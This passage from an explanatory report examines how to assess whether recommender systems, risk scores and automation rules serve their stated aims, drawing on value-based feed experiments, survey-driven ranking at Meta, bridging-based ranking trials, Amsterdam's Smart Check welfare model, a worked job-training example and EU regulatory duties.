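The researchers found no significant overall trend in recognition as people changed more sliders (p = 0.14). The drop after the first slider comes from an exploratory analysis (p = 0.02). This gives designers some reason to keep controls simple, but does not show how many to offer. People who could move every slider did not report significantly more effort than the others, though some complained of too many options. Some people with fewer sliders complained that they had to leave out values they cared about.

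Users may recognise a feed without wanting it, and the experiments cannot show which feed people would choose after using both for a while, because each participant used the system in a single session. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Shuffling the posts would also give a correlation near zero, so the figure shows only that the two feeds differed. It is not enough to establish Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' interpretation that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

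### How differently people read the same post

People who agree that caring matters may still disagree about which posts express it. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate the values expressed in 5,211 posts from X. Each person rated 30 posts after training and a short test. Everyone who rated a post saying "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it strongly expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. But they disagreed substantially about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about judging people, while others saw much less humility in it.

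To measure agreement, the researchers ranked the 19 values by how strongly a person saw each one in a post, then correlated that ranking with another person's or a model's. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| One person's reading compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
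| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model personalised to the reader | 0.334 |

The personalised model combined the trained GPT-4o's labels with the reader's answers to 25 calibration questions, each about one value in one post. The researchers chose the questions that had best revealed differences between people in an earlier test. The model predicted a reader's labels better than another reader's labels did, but most of the improvement over the original GPT-4o came from the general training. Personalisation added 0.040 to the correlation, and for that gain a platform would have to persuade each user to answer the 25 questions.

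Even 0.334 is low, partly because the measure is strict. If two people each see one faint value in a post, but different ones, they agree on the other 17 of the 19 values and still get a correlation slightly below zero. Some of the disagreement seems to come from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in posts.

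Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had checked their GPT-4o labels differently, by comparing them with the mean human rating. On a scale from 0 to 6, the labels were on average 0.95 points from that mean, while an individual rater was 1.07 points from the mean of the other raters. The model looks better on this check than in the table, but the check measures how well the model matches the average reader, while a user judges her feed by her own reading.

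Disagreement about which values a single post expresses may matter less for a whole feed. Epstein and colleagues found that caring and humility were among the values that raters disagreed about most. Yet participants in the first feed experiment recognised feeds ranked by either value nearly nine times in ten. Readers can recognise the value emphasised in a feed of twenty posts even if they would dispute the labels of several. Wrong labels are probably a bigger problem for someone trying to avoid a value, since she will notice each post that gets through.

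### Asking whether a video was worth watching

Platforms more often ask people about individual items than about their values. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey shown to randomly chosen users: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Few people see the survey on any given day, so Meta trained a model to predict how a user would answer for any video. The model relies mainly on the ranking system's existing predictions of user actions, so the survey answers in effect help decide how much each predicted action should count. The ranking system then modestly boosts videos with high predicted answers.

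According to users' answers, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rule identified as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta reported these results itself, without margins of error. We would also expect ratings to improve when a model is trained to predict answers to the same question.

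*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar test on 5.1% of a short-video platform's traffic. Questionnaire satisfaction and watch time both rose. The paper presents this as sustained value to users, but the test lasted only seven days.

These surveys leave out people who skip the question. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, corrected for this on Meta's behalf by giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond, defined by characteristics such as age, region and platform use. This works only if people who answer resemble those who don't in other ways. If irritated users skip surveys more often than contented users of the same age and habits, the platform will still look better than it is. POPROX, a news recommender run for research, also surveys readers who seldom click. *What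 News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that the POPROX team is looking into whether it needs incentives to get enough answers.

A survey can also serve the company's goal more than the user's. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions across 18 countries, which asked whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth her time, and how likely she was to return to the platform for similar posts. They favoured the third because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. In a 14-day trial, a ranking based on it improved engagement and retention. But a user may expect to return for videos she wishes she could stop watching, and if she said so honestly, the ranking would show her more of them.

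### Buttons and sliders

Explicit controls let users say what they want without waiting for a survey. Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, which temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a video and others like it. Such controls record what people want at the moment they use them, but most people don't use them. According to Stray and colleagues, many users don't know that the controls exist, don't understand what they do, or see no point in them. A platform that relied on controls would therefore get most of its information from an unusual minority of users.

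User satisfaction is a poor test of whether a control works. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which users were happier with a system after receiving controls that had random effects. In another study, users could adjust the diversity of their feeds, but their perception of that diversity did not correlate with the actual diversity. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' blind comparison avoids the first problem because people had to identify which feed followed their settings. Public field tests of controls seem scarce, so there is much less evidence about how controls perform on real platforms than about how surveys do.

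One proposed design shows users which posts would appear or disappear if they changed a setting. Another gives a button two purposes. For example, people press Facebook's "Care" reaction to comfort a friend, and the ranking could also use it as a signal. This could let people who would never open a settings page influence their feeds, though it would be less clear that they meant to.

### Posts that both sides approve of

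*Bridging-based ranking* favours items that people on opposed sides approve of. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, and 45% of each party approve of another. If the parties are the same size, the first post has more support overall, at 50% compared with 45%. A simple bridging rule would score each post by its approval in the less favourable party, so the second post would rank higher, with a score of 45% compared with 10%.

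Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested bridging and related methods during the 2024 US election campaign and its aftermath. A browser extension altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. Participants got either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives:

- posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning moved up
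- the same posts moved up, while insults and moral outrage moved down
- posts that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value replaced other political posts
- posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties replaced other political posts
- the feed gained news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. An effect this small would have fallen within the margin of error of the earlier experiments with Meta, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

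All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but only those for the ranking that also demoted outrage (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044) were individually significant. The ranking based on predicted approval from both parties, which comes closest to the definition of bridging, had no significant effect. It started late because of technical delays, and the trial may have been too small to distinguish the five rankings. Still, the evidence is stronger for this mixed group of changes than for cross-party approval in particular.

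The alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. A platform could therefore try such changes without expecting a large loss of engagement. But the researchers found no significant effect on empathy between groups, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

The trial covered only desktop computers, although most people read social media on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the last survey had 3,739 responses. A bridging score based on the average Republican and the average Democrat also ignores people who are neither, and it may rank a post low if it matters greatly to a small group and little to everyone else. In this trial, a language model predicted what partisans would approve of, so a post could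 score well without any Republican or Democrat actually approving of it.

### Objections to stated values

When asked what they value, people may describe the person they would like to be. Stray and colleagues warn of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. In the slider experiment, among people who could move every slider, the average correlation between their settings and their answers to the values questionnaire was 0.39, which suggests some gap between the two. People may have idealised their questionnaire answers, or they may want something different from a feed than from life, as when someone who values humility enjoys watching boxers boast.

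Sliders that show their effect immediately partly answer this objection, because users can see what they are asking for. Following a user's idealised answer can also be right if she is asking for help with a habit. A platform could let her try each feed for a month and then choose between them.

Ranking by stated values can also narrow a feed. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, ranking by stated preference similarly removed political tweets from the other side. A user who gives tradition a weight of −1 may rarely see a post that defends it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move a value from its usual level across all users, or adding posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal. Both remedies override part of what the user asked for, so the designer needs to justify them with something other than the user's stated values.

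The reason may be that other people are affected. In the trial of prosocial rankings, the ranking that added news produced the largest estimated fall in polarisation and also the largest fall in users' ratings of their experience (0.068 standard deviations). If less hostility between parties benefits everyone, those users had a worse experience for the public's benefit. The ranking that demoted outrage reduced polarisation by nearly as much without a significant fall in ratings, so the public's benefit and users' experience do not always conflict.

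Sometimes the person at risk is the user. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should withhold dieting videos from a user who wants them when her behaviour suggests an eating disorder and research links such videos to harm. Withholding them might protect her, but the platform would have to infer an illness she never disclosed and then act against her wishes.

Whoever controls the weights could also use them to push values on everyone else. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this risk for both platforms and governments. One safeguard is to let the affected groups help set the weights. Stray and colleagues describe a service that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Representatives of the groups involved helped define the ranking. This would be harder for a social media platform, which would first have to decide which groups its users and the wider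 public belong to, and who can speak for them.

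## Carrying out an assessment of a deployed system

An organisation that already runs a recommender, a risk score or an automation rule usually knows how well it predicts its target. Finding out whether the system serves its aim takes other evidence, and the methods in the earlier sections can supply most of it if the organisation uses them in a sensible order:

1. Write down the aim and who set it.
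2. List what nobody measures.
3. Check the target against an independent measure.
4. Vary the weights and thresholds to see who gains.
5. Fix in advance what result would force a change.
6. Test staff decisions with and without the system.
7. Track outcomes outside the target.

The fifth step comes before the two trials because people who have already seen a disappointing result can usually think of a reason to discount it.

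### An invented job-training service

Suppose a city runs a training service for unemployed residents, and its software does three things. A recommender orders the courses each person sees by how likely she is to complete them. A risk score estimates her chance of dropping out, and managers advise staff to phone anyone above 60%. An automation rule closes her case if she doesn't log in for 30 days. A year after the launch, the dashboard shows a completion rate of 76%, up from 54% before, and the managers are pleased.

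The first step is to look up what the service is for. The city council set it up to help residents into lasting work. The software vendor chose course completion as the target because training providers report completions every month. Nobody on the council discussed this choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an aim can change similarly as it passes through institutions. In its example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market.

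The second step is to list what is missing from the data. The service doesn't record whether people find jobs, how long they keep them, or whether the hours suit them. It has no record of residents who gave up on the online form. It also leaves closed cases out of its completion rate. Of 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,344 complete a course and the rule closes the cases of 240 others. The dashboard divides 1,344 by the remaining 1,760 and shows a completion rate of 76%, but the rate for everyone who enrolled is 67%. About nine points of the apparent improvement come from closing cases.

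### Comparing completion with lasting work

For the third step, the service obtains payroll records for people who enrolled before it had the software. It counts someone as having lasting work if she was employed for at least nine of the twelve months after her course was due to end. It looks separately at carers, people who look after a child or a sick relative.

| | Completed, short courses | Completed, long courses | Lasting work, short courses | Lasting work, long courses |
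|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 70% | 40% | 26% | 38% |
| Others | 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Both groups complete short courses more often. But short courses mostly lead to warehouse and restaurant jobs with changing shifts, which are hard to keep for someone who has to collect a child from school. So for carers, completion is a misleading proxy, much as spending was for Black patients in the health-cost study.

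These records can only suggest that there is a problem. Carers who chose long courses may have been more determined or had more help at home, in which case the course made less difference than it appears to in the table. Payroll records also miss people who became self-employed, so the service should interview a sample of those who seem to have no work.

### Changing the weights and the deadline

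The recommender currently scores a course by the predicted chance of completion. Suppose the service adds the predicted chance of lasting work, multiplied by a weight w. For a typical carer, a short course then scores 0.70 + 0.26w and a long one 0.40 + 0.38w, so the long course ranks first once w exceeds 2.5. For a typical person in the other group, the short course ranks first at any positive weight, so the choice of weight mainly affects carers.

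The service can forecast the effect on 800 carers by assuming that three-quarters of them take the top-ranked type of course and that the past rates still hold.

| Forecast for 800 carers | w = 0 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Take a short course | 600 | 200 |
| Complete their course | 500 | 380 |
| Find lasting work | 232 | 280 |

With the higher weight, 48 more carers would get lasting work, and the service would have 120 fewer completions. If the city pays the service per completion, the service's managers have a reason to leave the weight at zero.

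The 30-day deadline needs to be assessed the same way. In the old records, 60 of every 100 people who went 30 days without logging in logged in again within the next 30 days. Closing all 100 cases makes sense only if leaving an abandoned case open is at least 1.5 times as bad as closing an active one. An open case burdens the service very little, whereas someone whose active case is closed has to apply again and wait.

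An assessor's conclusion about who gains can also depend on which errors they count. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
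| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. If the groups differ in the share of applications that really need investigation, a model that makes any false alarms can't equalise all four. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then changed how much each past case counted in training, which nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities in tests.

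In a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. It also flagged too many people overall. More than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. An organisation can use experiments with old data to choose which weights to try, but they can't replace a trial.

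### Deciding what would force a change

Before its own trial, the training service agrees a rule with the council. If the share of people in lasting work falls by four percentage points or more among carers, people over 50 or people with disabilities, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, the service has a month to stop ranking courses by completion alone. The rule covers only three groups because comparing thirty would probably show a fall in at least one by chance.

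The rule is useful only if the trial is large enough to trigger it. With 800 carers on each side, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, but with 80 it would be about 14, and the trial could miss even a large fall. A service with so few carers would need to run the trial for longer or agree to act on weaker evidence.

Amsterdam had set a condition too. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the responsible alderman ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Stopping may well have been right, but no pilot could have met a condition of certainty, since every estimate of bias has a margin of error. With a numerical limit, the developers would have known what they had to achieve.

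### A year with and without the system

The service now enrols 4,000 new people and assigns half of them at random to the old process, in which advisers suggest courses and nobody's case closes automatically. Amsterdam's pilot had no comparison group like this because the model had completely replaced the old screening. The city says the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. Screening a comparison group the old way during the pilot could have helped settle the disagreement.

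For the sixth step, the service also tests the risk score by itself. It shows advisers the scores for a random half of the 2,000 people in the system group, and the advisers make 300 calls to each half. They make 150 calls to people above the 60% threshold when the scores are hidden and 240 when they are shown, so the scores clearly affect whom they call. But 30 of the extra 90 calls go to people who left their course because they had found a job, which the score counts as dropping out.

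Completion is 68.7% with the scores and 65.7% without, and lasting work is 39.6% with them and 39.2% without. Either difference could be due to chance. Advisers may also have applied what they learned from the scores to everyone, which would hide some of the effect. Assigning whole offices to work with or without the scores would avoid this, but the service would need many offices.

The seventh step takes another year, until the payroll records are complete.

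| | Old process | With the system | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers who completed | 380 of 800 (47.5%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | +12.5 |
| Others who completed | 690 of 1,200 (57.5%) | 864 of 1,200 (72%) | +14.5 |
| Carers in lasting work | 280 of 800 (35%) | 224 of 800 (28%) | −7.0 |
| Others in lasting work | 510 of 1,200 (42.5%) | 564 of 1,200 (47%) | +4.5 |
| Everyone in lasting work | 790 of 2,000 (39.5%) | 788 of 2,000 (39.4%) | −0.1 |

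Completions rose in both groups, but 56 fewer carers found lasting work. The total hardly changed, so the seventh step detects the drop only because the service counted carers separately. The confidence interval for carers runs from −11.5 to −2.5 points, so the rule agreed with the council applies.

The earlier steps help explain the fall. Because of the move to short courses, the service had expected 232 carers in lasting work, close to the actual 224. The difference of eight could be due to chance or to the closing rule. The service can now try a weight of 3 on a random group of new applicants before using it for everybody.

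The assessment also has to allow enough time for that trial. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* describes how YouTube's engagement fell when the company demoted clickbait, then recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos. A two-week test would have ended before the recovery.

### What published measures leave out

An evaluator using a typical fairness measure from the research literature would probably have passed this system. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures from 257 computing papers that claimed to assess whether AI systems follow ethical principles. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Most assessed the model (57%) or its output (43%), and some assessed both. Only a quarter assessed how people interact with the output.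 In the training service, a measure of the model might compare how accurately it predicts completion for carers and for others. The model could be equally accurate for both groups and still send carers to the wrong courses.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for judging the result, and few papers discussed where to set the threshold. Apart from some work on energy use and emissions, the measures took little account of time, although harm often builds up gradually. To address these gaps, the training service needed measurements linked to people's working lives, a limit agreed in advance and a second year of data.

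About 17% of the measures relied on people's reports of their own perceptions, such as whether they trusted a system. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to tell what harm these measures indicate, but warn against ignoring them. A carer's complaint that the recommended jobs all have night shifts may be the first evidence of harm that the service gets.

The review covers measures that computing researchers proposed, mostly before late 2023. It doesn't show what organisations do in practice, and it leaves out much relevant work in other fields, such as economists' trials of job programmes. But a designer who picks a measure from a software toolkit is likely to find the same gaps.

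### Who should set the aim

So far we have taken the council's aim as given, but the people involved could reasonably want different things. Managers want completions, because the budget depends on them. Advisers want a caseload they can handle. Carers want hours they can keep, and other jobseekers may want the fastest route to a wage. Taxpayers and the children of carers also have an interest, though neither group uses the service.

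Organisations often consult such people without letting them choose the target. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) examined 80 research papers that called their approach participatory and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects asked people about particular settings instead of giving them power over the main design decisions. Suppose the training service asks carers what courses they would like and adds the evening bookkeeping course they request, but still ranks courses by completion. The course takes six months and many people don't finish it, so the recommender puts it near the bottom of the list.

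Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed had a similar limit. The company surveyed thousands of users about which content they found meaningful and used their answers to train a model to predict "meaningful interactions". Partnership on AI points out that users supplied the data but had no say in choosing the measure. Facebook estimated that related changes to its video product reduced time on the site by about 5%, so it was evidently willing to give up some engagement. It published no evaluation of whether people were better off.

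Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, which advised the city in March 2022 to stop developing Smart Check. The Participation Council objected to treating age as a sign of possible fraud and to processing so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications. In response, the developers removed some variables from the model, but they went ahead with the pilot. The city describes participation as crucial, but the project ended only in November 2023, after the pilot and a critical report from an outside expert. The city council confirmed the decision the following April.

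For a public service, elected representatives are the natural people to set the general aim, because they answer to everyone who pays for it or might need it. A group that includes jobseekers and advisers, who know what completion figures leave out, should then have to agree to the target. Jobseekers shouldn't decide alone, because those who take part will seldom include people who never managed to enrol.

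### Letting stakeholders vote on donations

The food-donation service that Stray and colleagues describe gave participants more direct power. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff chose recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

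Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought the charity should choose recipients. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty and the date of the last donation, and a computer inferred how much weight they gave each factor. They could also write their own scoring rules, then pick whichever of the two models better reflected their beliefs. The method affected the answers, and one member of staff emphasised travel time when she compared pairs but poverty and income when she wrote rules.

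For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations. If there are 100 organisations, the one ranked first by a model gets 99 points, the second gets 98 and the last gets none. The system adds up the points from all the models and recommends the organisations with the highest totals, and a member of staff makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations to 100 if one receives them all.

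| | Staff | Participants' system |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

On these figures, the charity could share food more evenly, send more of it to poor areas and shorten the journeys. Participants said they trusted the process, and staff discovered they had overestimated how much volunteers cared about travel time.

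The test was a simulation, however, and applied only some of the constraints that staff had faced. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so equal shares alone don't show that a design is good. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare the system with one that staff had designed alone, so some of the improvement may have come from simply using an algorithm. All but one of the participants were white, and the people who eat the food didn't take part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. The study is good evidence that people without technical training can set a system's weights, but weaker evidence that their participation produced the better results.

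### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, their ranking criteria and any options users have to change them, according to Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*.

Very large platforms must also assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they launch any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks (Prighter, *Risk assessment*, 2025). The assessment must consider the design of their recommenders, and they must keep the supporting documents for three years. The law firm Freshfields lists other duties, including offering a version of the recommender that does not rely on profiling, giving vetted researchers access to data, and undergoing an outside audit every year.

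The AI Act covers a wider range of organisations. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use such systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must identify who could be harmed and how, and say what they will do if harm occurs.

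Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, and those sections contain the rules on oversight and rights assessments. The new dates are:

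- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in education or employment
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Public authorities may have more time to bring systems they already use into compliance. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the proposal was adopted, gives a deadline of 2 August 2030. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still shows a milestone in that month.

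If the training service were in the EU, the Digital Services Act would probably not apply, since a city's list of courses is not an online platform. The recommender might count as high-risk under the AI Act if it largely determined what training people could get. The closing rule would probably fall outside the AI Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. However, EU data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions.

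### Why compliance is not evidence of success

The service could meet every duty in the AI Act and still leave carers worse off. Advisers could have the authority to overrule the recommender and seldom see a reason to. The rights assessment could name carers as a group at risk and promise a complaints procedure, but a carer who loses her job after four months is unlikely to blame the order in which courses were listed, so she is unlikely to complain. An inspector would find the documents complete and would need payroll records to discover the fall in lasting work.

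A published list of parameters has the same limitation. The service could truthfully and clearly announce that it ranks courses by predicted completion, but readers couldn't tell from this whether completing a course helps anyone find work.

A system can also serve its aim while breaking the law. Suppose the service changes its weights and more carers find lasting work as a result. If it also stops people's benefits automatically when they decline a course, and gives them no way to reach a member of staff, it may well violate their right to have a person review the decision, and the better employment figures would not be a defence.
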